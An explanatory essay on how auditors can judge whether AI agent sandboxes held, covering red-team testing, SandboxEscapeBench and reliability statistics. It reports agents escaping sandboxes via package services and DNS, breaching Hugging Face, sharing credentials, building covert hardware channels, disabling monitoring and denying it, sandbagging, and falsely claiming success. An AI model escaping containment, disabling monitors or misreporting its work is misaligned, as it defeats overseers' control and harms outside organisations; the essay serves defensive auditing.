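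Testers usually work on a copy of the sandbox inside a second, outer sandbox, in case they break out of the copy. The outer sandbox has to be checked too. Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for OpenAI, told some models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. A misconfiguration had left the environment online, and the target's name happened to match a real domain. According to OpenAI, one model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

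### One success against many failures

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who tests only a small sample needs to know how the circuit works inside to conclude anything about the other pairs. A sandbox is harder to test because nobody can list everything an attacker might try.

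If the red team crosses the boundary once, it has disproved the claim that the boundary stops crossings of that kind in that configuration, even if a thousand other attempts fail. But the company's own agents may never have tried to cross, so containment may still have held. The auditor has to check the logs to find out.

A failed attack supports the claim that the sandbox contains the agent only to the extent that the attack could have worked if a route out existed. Suppose the auditor thinks, before the test, that a route out exists with probability p, and that the team would find it with probability s, the test's sensitivity. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a route exists falls to p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). Starting from 50%, a clean result lowers it to about 9% if the sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 44% if the sensitivity is 20%. If the team had no chance of finding the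 route, the probability stays at 50%.

### From "the red team failed" to "containment held"

Companies tend to present a failed attack as if the conclusion followed directly. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The team attacked the same sandbox that the agents ran in.
2. The team was at least as capable and persistent as the agents.
3. Every route out was in scope.
4. If the team had crossed, somebody would have noticed.
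5. Nothing relevant changed afterwards.

Therefore the agents didn't cross either.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because an agent may succeed by luck where the red team failed. Repeated tests reduce that chance by an amount that can be estimated statistically. But in most real cases at least one premise is doubtful, and that doubt is usually larger than the uncertainty that repeated tests can remove.

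**Does the test copy match the real sandbox?** Red teams usually attack a copy of the sandbox, because a successful attack could damage the machines that do the real work. Suppose the design document includes an IPv6 firewall rule that the real sandbox lacks. If an engineer builds the copy from that document, the red team will correctly report that the firewall dropped its IPv6 packets, but the result won't hold for the real sandbox. The company can largely prevent this by building the copy from the same files as the original, comparing the two by script, and repeating harmless attacks on the real machines, such as sending an IPv6 packet to a server that the auditor controls. Configuration records are the evidence for whether the real machines stayed the same after the tests.

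An agent may have far more time to attack the sandbox than the testers did. Four people working for eight hours on day 20 spent 32 hours in total. If the company ran 50 copies of its agent around the clock for 90 days, the copies worked 108,000 hours. Nearly all of that time went on fixing bugs, but the copies would have matched the red team's hours by spending 0.03% of it on the boundary.

More time can also reverse a result. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the security of OpenAI's agent systems. OpenAI reports that the center's experts first judged the flaws they found to be unexploitable, then found an attack that worked about half the time. A team with a shorter deadline might have reported no exploitable flaws.

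It is best to give the testers advantages that the agent won't have, such as the source code and a list of suspected flaws. A hint can save weeks of exploration, though it helps some testers more than others. When Marchand and colleagues told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. The same hint helped OpenAI's GPT-5 little, except when its token budget was very small.

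**Did the scope cover every route?** A red-team test's scope normally excludes something, and the agent may escape through the excluded part. In July, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, in a package service the agents were allowed to use. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents didn't need access to such a service, because they could ask someone outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location. That would leave fewer routes to test, and removing a route is often easier than testing it well.

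SandboxEscapeBench does not test whether agents can use signals through shared hardware, escape from virtual-machine software, or persuade a member of staff to help. By October, OpenAI's agents had done the first two.

The company can avoid part of the problem by defining the scope by outcome: the team succeeds if the secret string reaches the outside server by any method that doesn't involve deceiving staff. Even with an unlimited scope, the team won't think of every route, so the test proves less than it seems to, but the contract can't have ruled out the route that mattered.

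A red-team test can miss an escape. If an agent gets out by an unexpected path but doesn't find the flag, the scoring script records the run as a failure. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended escape paths, including one where models logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with its default password. They found such shortcuts by reading transcripts of successful runs. A shortcut that didn't lead to the flag would have been in the transcripts of failed runs instead.

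People can also see an agent cross the sandbox boundary without treating it as a crossing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its teams spotted signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A company can test whether its monitoring detects a boundary crossing by having someone deliberately send a harmless string out of the sandbox and checking whether an alert fires. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a good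 result for this type of attack, but it is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar one because OpenAI had studied this attack closely before running the replay.

The test took place on day 20, so its result covers the whole period only if the sandbox stayed the same from day 1 to day 90. Engineers update software and edit firewall rules, and outsiders publish vulnerabilities. Agents can make changes too. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that in early October two agents at OpenAI weakened its monitoring while working on internal programming tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission.

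To find out whether a red-team result still holds, a company has to test again, both on a schedule and after every significant change. Between tests, it depends on its change records.

### Planting weaknesses to measure a test

Someone outside the red team can measure a test's sensitivity by planting flaws. They build, say, twelve copies of the sandbox, put one flaw in each of ten, and leave two unchanged. The team attacks all twelve without knowing which are which. If it escapes from seven of the ten flawed copies, its sensitivity to flaws of that sort is around 70%, with a wide margin of error because the sample is small. If it escapes from either unchanged copy, it has found a real flaw in the sandbox.

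The 70% is probably an upper limit, because the planted flaws come from a list of known flaws, and the flaw that lets an agent out may not be on any list. A team that always spots a missing firewall rule could have no chance of finding an unknown kernel bug.

Testing with old flaws helps somewhat. The company can reinstall a version of the proxy from before a serious bug was discovered and see whether the team finds the bug without being told about it. This is harder than finding a mistake that an engineer made up for the exercise, because the proxy's own developers once missed the bug. An AI tester, however, may identify the bug from descriptions in its training data rather than by examining the proxy.

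### What SandboxEscapeBench measures

SandboxEscapeBench is the most thorough published test built on planted weaknesses. It has 18 tasks, each a container or group of containers with a known weakness. The weakness is in the software that manages many containers at once in four tasks, the software that runs a single container in eight, and the kernel in six. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional with experience of container escapes, and two other experts checked the grades. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take such a person less than half an hour.

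The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights. It is told that it is in a container and that its job is to escape, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a flag stored in a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside an outer sandbox. In the original study, published in March 2026, each model had five runs at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. Many runs cost about a dollar.

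The large models did well at levels 1 and 2, where the weaknesses are mostly configuration mistakes that developers make in a hurry. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%). No model escaped at level 4 or 5. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

The zeros at the top were gone in less than two months, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The newer models also had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, so the two sets of totals don't compare the models alone. A company that had relied on the March zeros to rule out kernel exploits by agents would have been wrong by the summer. The paper warns that a weakness may still be exploitable even if no run succeeds at a given budget.

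In the long runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it, including in all 14 runs that Mythos Preview failed. The benchmark scores a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. An auditor should probably list crashes separately, since a crash can also open a boundary, as the firewall crash did on day 41.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular company's sandbox will leak, because the researchers chose and planted the weaknesses and left out the monitoring that a real deployment would have. The company's sandbox might have none of the 18 weaknesses, or it might have one that the benchmark doesn't include. Marchand and colleagues say that their results don't give the likelihood of a compromise in a defended production system. The benchmark rates agents' ability to escape, which can help an auditor interpret a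 test of the company's sandbox. If an agent can't escape from any level 3 container, its failure to escape from the company's sandbox is poor evidence that the sandbox has no flaw of that difficulty.

### Whether agents try as hard as they can

Some models stop partway through a red-team test. Marchand and colleagues counted how often a model stopped calling its tools before its tokens ran out, and how often it reported success in a run that it had failed.

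| Model | Runs in which it escaped | Failed runs that it abandoned early | Failed runs in which it claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have reduced its skill as an agent, but say that they can't identify the cause. Refusals could explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and language that looked like a refusal, often a request for authorisation, appeared partway through about 46% of its runs. The 27% therefore reflects both the model's ability to escape and its tendency to refuse, and an attacker who got round the refusals might achieve a higher escape rate with the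 same model.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The company can state the authorisation clearly in the prompt, use models from more than one developer, and throw out any run that ended with most of its budget unused. False claims of success don't affect the score if it depends only on whether the model retrieved the flag.

An agent that holds back on purpose would be a harder problem. It might have a reason to underperform if it understood that its findings would lead to stronger sandboxes. Planted weaknesses would expose an agent that makes little effort everywhere, but not one that reports the planted flaws and conceals a real one. To help catch such an agent, the company can have people and other models read the transcripts, and can use detectors outside the sandbox that don't depend on the agent's report. Neither defence is complete, so for a high-stakes boundary it makes sense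 to employ human testers as well.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2026

In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments. On 20 September, a research model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service. Either the August testers missed that route, or it was outside their scope, or the misconfiguration came later. Each explanation would violate a different assumption behind treating a failed attack as evidence that the sandbox is secure.

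After the September escape, OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, and strengthened the sandbox. On 23 October it published the results of a much larger set of attacks in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes a test in which teams of agents, working in parallel, tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents from which they were supposed to be isolated. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including a forthcoming version of GPT-6 Astra for security work. They attacked isolated copies of the research infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details, and documents describing possible weaknesses.

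Some tests assumed that the inner layers had already failed. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine, and OpenAI tested whether it could still reach the internet. This is a sensible way to test a layered system, because it exercises the outer layers even when the inner ones would have stopped the agent.

In a public summary quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that the agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. An agent could still have found a route that was hard to use, or an easy one that would have set off an alarm. The full post has a section headed "Finding novel paths to the internet", which suggests that the agents found at least something. The summary gives one result for all the agents, without separating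 those that began inside the sandbox from those that began with control of the host.

**Internal boundaries.** OpenAI asked a group of agents to leave their virtual machines and run code on the hosts, and they did so by finding and exploiting a series of vulnerabilities, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. The agents also found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) mentions one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that affected several common server programs.

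**Communication between isolated agents.** The agents also exchanged made-up secrets through shared hardware while running in separate virtual machines with no network connection and no shared writable files. They found three more covert channels in other shared resources. Tom's Hardware reports that in most of these tests OpenAI either pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol for using it, and that most of the channels were slow and difficult to exploit. The tests therefore show that the channels can carry information, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would discover one unaided during a coding task.

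The successes show that those virtual machines, as configured, could not hold agents of that strength with that much help. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual-machine products and added checks for collaboration between models to its monitoring. Because of these changes, the results no longer describe the sandbox in use.

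The internet result comes closest to a clean test. It is hard to object that the testers were too weak, since few attackers will have OpenAI's source code and that many tokens. But OpenAI built the copies, chose the scope, ran the attacks and judged the outcome, and its summary doesn't say how often the same agents would have found a planted route. The real system also keeps some connections to outside networks so that staff can run and monitor experiments. An auditor would want to know whether the copies had those connections too.

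OpenAI now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run, according to Clubic. This addresses much of the concern about changes made after an earlier test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, lists sandboxing alongside model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring, so the company doesn't treat the sandbox as sufficient on its own.

### Whether an agent tries to get out

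In all these tests, the testers told the agent to escape, so the results measure its capability to escape. A test of propensity gives the agent an ordinary task and records whether it tries to cross the sandbox boundary without being asked.

In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) contrasts two cases from 2026. Anthropic instructed a model to break out of its sandbox. The model did, and then also e-mailed a researcher, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well in an evaluation, without specific instructions to break in. Only the e-mail and the Hugging Face attack are evidence of propensity. Gold also reports that every frontier model in a recent set of AISI tests tried to cheat at least some of the time.

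The escape on 20 September could serve as a template for a propensity test. According to Diario TI, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from some clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. The sandbox blocked its attempts to contact search engines directly. The agent then noticed that DNS queries could get out, and used them to question a public chatbot. A test can reproduce the harmless goal, the inadequate permitted tool and the gap in the sandbox. The gap would lead to a monitored dead end, and the testers would count how many agents go through it.

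Whether an agent will use a gap in its sandbox depends partly on the model. OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop at a sandbox restriction and return to the user, whereas a new model it built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The task, the wording of the prompt and the length of the run probably matter too, and it may also matter whether the agent suspects that the gap is a trap.

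Propensity tests bear directly on the claim that nothing crossed in the 90 days, since an agent that never tries will rarely get out, but they are not evidence that the boundary works. They also need to be very large if the company runs a lot of tasks. Suppose the agent tries to cross the boundary in one task out of 10,000. In 30,000 tasks over the 90 days, the company should expect about three attempts. A propensity test of 1,000 tasks beforehand would have had about a 90% chance of finding none.

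## How much a series of clean tests shows

A test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss an agent that tries to get out once in 10,000 tasks. Auditors can reverse the calculation to find the highest rate of crossings that a clean series of tests can't rule out. Medical researchers do the same when a drug trial finds no sign of a side effect.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose every test run has the same probability p of a crossing, and no run affects another. One run stays clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

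(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small drug trials. Above about 30 runs the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean runs, the true crossing rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 runs in deployment would produce about 1,000 crossings.

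| Clean test runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Crossings in 100,000 deployed runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 63,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The company needs three times as many tests as deployed runs to get the last column down to one, and about 5.8 million tests to bring the chance of any crossing below 5%.

The 5% is roughly the chance that a sandbox with a 1% rate would pass all 300 tests, not the chance that its rate is above 1%.

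*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The same question applies to sandbox tests. If the scoring script detects only half of all crossings, the true crossing rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 clean runs.

The bound also applies only to runs like those tested. If 300 agents try to escape and fail, the bound probably applies to ordinary coding runs too, since an agent trying to escape should cross the sandbox boundary more often than one fixing bugs. But 300 clean coding runs put no limit on how often an agent would escape if it tried.

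### The likelihood ratio

An auditor's confidence that the sandbox is sound should depend partly on what the auditor believed before the test, so the 3/n bound isn't enough to determine it. Under Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies the odds held before the test by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

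For example, an auditor might think the sandbox is equally likely to have no route out or to have a flaw that lets the agent out in 1% of runs. A series of 300 clean runs is certain if there is no route out, but has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, if the flaw exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20, and the odds move from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. A more sceptical auditor who started at 4:1 against the sandbox would end at about 5:1 in its favour, or 84%.

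If the possible flaw lets the agent out in only one run in 10,000, the likelihood ratio for the same 300 runs is 1.03, and an auditor who started out 50% confident that the flaw was absent ends at 51%. The tests are therefore almost no evidence against a flaw this rare, though they are good evidence against a common one.

In practice the auditor has to consider every possible rate, and there are several ways to represent complete ignorance about which is correct. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the chance of a crossing in the next run after 300 clean ones is 1 in 302. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1 in 602. Over 100,000 runs, the expected number of crossings is about 330 under the first prior and 170 under the second. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends that analysts use what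 they know about the system.

### Three blocked attempts and 141,006 runs

OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online early on 6 July 2026, after agents had compromised the old one. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed with an error at 12:56 UTC that day. An agent reached the internet about 35 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

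If the three blocked attempts had been independent tests, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below about 63%. A service that let through half of all requests would still block three in a row one time in eight.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the attempts weren't a random sample. Agents chose what to try, and three requests in quick succession may well have been variations on one idea. The timeline also lists key events rather than every attempt. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, so the number and kind of agents may have changed between the failures and the success.

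Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which the company's models could have reached the internet. The review found six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If new runs went wrong independently at the same rate, a tester would need about 70,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance.

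These numbers are also illustrative. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation in the same test scenario, so they were closer to one event than to four. Counting three incidents instead of six runs halves the rate and doubles the number of runs needed, to about 141,000. But all six runs involved test environments from one outside firm, and a tester who concentrated on those environments would probably have needed far fewer runs.

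A reviewer who can read all past runs doesn't need to sample them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

### When one run affects another

The formula multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if the runs are independent. They are not independent if agents share what they learn. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents were posting the exact form of request that made the package service contact other addresses, so that other agents could see it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted those too. Once a discovery is posted, other agents can use it without having to make it themselves. A company whose agents average one crossing in 100,000 runs might therefore see none for a year and then hundreds in an afternoon.

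Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of varied tests. Suppose a team runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing each time. The team has 300 runs but effectively only 30 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

Testers can make runs more independent by giving each agent a new virtual machine and no shared storage. But if the deployed agents share a package store, as in the 90-day example, such tests leave out what makes the group dangerous. Each trial should then be a whole group working together for as long as the deployed group would. One clean trial only bounds the chance of an escape per trial below 95%.

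*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out what an assessor can claim when test runs may be correlated. In its model, the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed, so results can come in streaks. In the extreme case, where every run repeats the result of the one before, 300 clean runs provide no more evidence than one.

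Researchers have found that assuming test results are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes too optimistic, and that a series with a few failures can justify more confidence than a clean one. The likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence against long streaks, while an unbroken run of successes could come from either a reliable system or one whose results come in streaks. If an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests can eventually lower that confidence further.

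### When the rate changes

The formula is also valid only if p stays the same. An attacker who adapts will change p, because a rejected request shows which form the filter blocks, and the next attempt can use a different one.

Training can also change the rate. According to OpenAI, the research agents that found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July had been in training while the earlier message board and route to the internet existed. They may have learned then that the package service was worth probing. If so, their rate was higher than that of a model without this experience, even in an identical sandbox.

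Engineers who test self-driving cars face a related problem when they want to use safe driving in one set of conditions as evidence about another. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions justify 84.4% confidence that the car is reliable enough. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.

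Even this modest gain depends on the new conditions being no worse than the old. In the example they are easier, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of the total instead of 14%. A company that upgrades its agent usually makes them harder. Nobody knows in advance how much more often the new model will escape, but if it escapes ten times as often as the old one, an escape rate of up to 10% is still consistent with 300 clean tests of the old model.

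### Standing faults and rare discoveries

Whether a clean series is informative depends heavily on the kind of flaw the testers are looking for.

A standing fault is a gap open to anyone who tries it, such as the missing IPv6 rule or a network path that somebody forgot to close. A single direct probe can reveal it. A rare discovery is an escape route that an agent first has to find, usually by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and thousands of runs can miss it.

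Anthropic's incidents came from a persistent misconfiguration that left machines connected to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed until the review. A run could end in a break-in only if a model used that connection and then attacked something real. Trying to load an outside web page from each machine before the evaluations would have made the fault obvious, because that test needs only the connection. Anthropic agrees that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped. It contrasts its case with OpenAI's July escape, which was a rare discovery.

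A failed probe is evidence about only one path at one time, so the tester has to list every path (IPv4, IPv6, DNS, the proxy, and each type of machine) and probe each one repeatedly. Probing at regular intervals works better here than probing at random times. An hourly probe would certainly have caught the six-hour outage on day 41, which 25 probes at random times would probably have missed.

If an agent finds a flaw in only one in 20,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 95% chance of missing it, but the agent has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 100,000 deployed runs.

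Repeating the same test improves the odds of finding a flaw slowly, and giving the agent hints and source code can improve them much faster. If this help raises the agent's chance of finding the flaw in a single run from one in 20,000 to one in 200, it improves the odds as much as running the test 100 times as often.

A rare discovery can become a fault that agents exploit repeatedly, because once a method is written down, the next agent only has to read it. On 11 July one of OpenAI's agents worked out how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files, and agents in separate evaluations then reproduced the technique. The company running the tests can also use known methods, by adding every known escape to its list of direct probes.

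### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft engineers encountered the limits of clean tests decades ago. Their usual target for critical systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that software had met that target.

They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. If the software has run for a time t0 without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

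t0 / (t0 + t)

Setting t equal to t0 gives 50%, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. For the sandbox, 90 clean days would give an even chance of another 90, but a 95% chance of only four or five more.

An observer who already strongly believes the software is reliable can claim more from the same tests, but most of the support for that claim comes from the prior belief. For example, an engineer who sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing and wants to claim an even chance of another million hours without failure must essentially have believed that before testing began.

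Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up and get fixed first, so those that remain are harder to find. Red-team tests will probably follow the same pattern, with configuration mistakes turning up in the first week and kernel bugs much later, if at all.

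Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that reliability is even harder to quantify if the failure rate changes over time.

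Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, which is relevant to any sandbox with several layers. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in a trillion. But they saw no feasible way to show by testing that the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. The true rate could be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failures.

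Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would have been if the versions had failed independently. For the same reason, if a company's virtual machine and firewall each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the company can't multiply the two and report a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. If the firewall runs on the host, an agent that breaks out of the virtual machine onto the host may get past the firewall too.

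The 50% result follows mathematically from its assumptions, but the case against measuring independence is somewhat less conclusive. Butler and Finelli argue that every known approach ends up requiring an impractical amount of testing, and they concede that someone might find a new approach.

Sandboxes are easier to test than aircraft in some respects. One crossing in 100,000 runs is a much looser target than one failure in a billion hours, and a company can run thousands of agents at once. At SandboxEscapeBench's typical price of about a dollar a run, 300,000 runs might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that tests can establish very high reliability for a slow system if they run much faster than the system does in normal use.

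The reliability of the test equipment also limits what clean tests can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that once computers can run very large numbers of tests, the main doubt shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including the part that decides whether each test passed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the detector in a sandbox test is disconnected and will report every run as clean. A leaky sandbox then has at least a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the likelihood ratio favoring a secure sandbox over a leaky one can never exceed 20, even after a billion clean runs. An auditor would learn more from sending a harmless string across the boundary to see whether the detector reacts than from running another million tests.

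Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers say they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system, the evidence, and the level of confidence the claim requires.

### Letting earlier evidence count

People rarely come to a system knowing nothing about it. They may have reviewed the design or seen similar systems work. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose a way to use that knowledge. They start with the probability that the software has no relevant fault at all, written here as f. If it does have one, it fails on each use with probability q. The chance of surviving n uses is then

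f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. If a design review justifies 90% confidence that a sandbox has no escape route of the kinds in scope, the chance of no such crossing is at least 90% for any number of runs. Clean tests alone can't support a bound that holds for every number of runs.

An assessor usually can't say how large q would be. Rushby and colleagues therefore use the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction consistent with the evidence. The table shows what their method predicts for a sandbox with 1,000 clean runs, and what an observer who starts out thinking every rate equally likely would predict.

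| Further runs | Chance that all are clean, with no prior evidence | Chance that all are clean, with 90% prior confidence that no route exists (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1% | just over 90% |

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case prediction to collections of possible starting beliefs.

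Somebody has to justify the 90%. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a particular type of flaw, or counting how many such systems have run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that industry had collected little of this evidence even for ordinary safety-critical software. The record for agent sandboxes is shorter and not very encouraging. OpenAI hardened and tested its research environment in August 2026, and an agent got out in September. A reviewer who claims 90% for a similar system should be able to explain how it differs.

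A company can also limit how much it claims at one time. Rushby and colleagues point out that before an aircraft type's first flight, regulators need only enough evidence for the first few months with a small fleet, not for the type's whole lifetime. A clean record in those months then supports a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a worst-case prediction over a limited future period.

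The company in the 90-day example could do the same by starting with 1,000 runs, then allowing 10,000, with direct probes throughout. If it switches to a stronger model on day 97, it keeps the confidence it gained from examining the sandbox's design, because no agent can use a route that doesn't exist. But the clean runs came from a weaker agent, so the company should return to a small number of runs and restart the count.

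## Whether the tested sandbox was the one that ran

The red team attacked a copy of the sandbox on day 20, so its result covers the 90 days only if the copy matched the real machines and those machines didn't change. Engineers use "drift" to mean a gradual departure from the approved configuration. To rule out drift and an initial mismatch, the auditor needs records of what each machine was running. Records can be wrong, so the auditor also needs regular attempts to cross the boundary from inside.

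### A snapshot for every run

The control software can record the sandbox's configuration each time it starts a run. A useful record lists the machine's image (the packaged files it starts from), the kernel version, the firewall rules, the network routes and DNS settings, the proxy's version and settings, any shared folders, and the model and its tools. The software should read the firewall rules from the running system rather than the configuration file, because on day 41 the file was intact while the firewall was down. It should store the record with the run's number and time, somewhere the agent can't write.

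A script can then compare all 30,000 snapshots with one from the red team's copy. If the copy had the IPv6 rule and the real machines didn't, none would match, and the auditor would know that the red team had tested a different sandbox. More often, probably, only some will match. Suppose 21,400 runs match, 8,560 differ only because the company upgraded the proxy on day 64, and 40 have no snapshot because the recorder failed. The red team's result still applies to the virtual machines in the 8,560 later runs, but somebody has to test the new proxy. The auditor should look at the 40 runs without snapshots first, since whatever stopped the recorder may have changed the sandbox too.

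Signed images make part of the snapshot hard to fake. When the company's build system finishes an image, it calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single byte, and signs it with a private key. The host checks the signature before it starts a machine and rejects an altered image. A valid signature shows that the image came from the key holder and hasn't changed since, but not that it was configured correctly. If the IPv6 rule was missing when the engineer built the image, the signature will still be valid on all 90 days. Many important settings are also outside the image, so an engineer can start a correctly signed container with excessive privileges or attach a signed virtual machine to a network with open internet access.

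A change record gives the reason for a change, who approved it and when it took effect. By comparing these records with the snapshots, an auditor can find two problems that the records alone don't reveal. If a snapshot contains a firewall rule that no record mentions, somebody changed the firewall without approval. If a record describes a rule that never appears in a snapshot, the change didn't take effect.

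### A settings file that can fail silently

Large customers of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can control it through a central settings file, which determines, for example, which plugins developers may use and whether they can skip approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it hourly. An auditor can learn from the file's history what policy the customer had published at 10:00, but a session may have used the previous version until almost 11:00.

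On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for this file. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a blog post by a consultancy that sells agent systems, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A misplaced comma could therefore have left every developer's machine unrestricted, even though the repository contained a sensible policy and the change record was approved.

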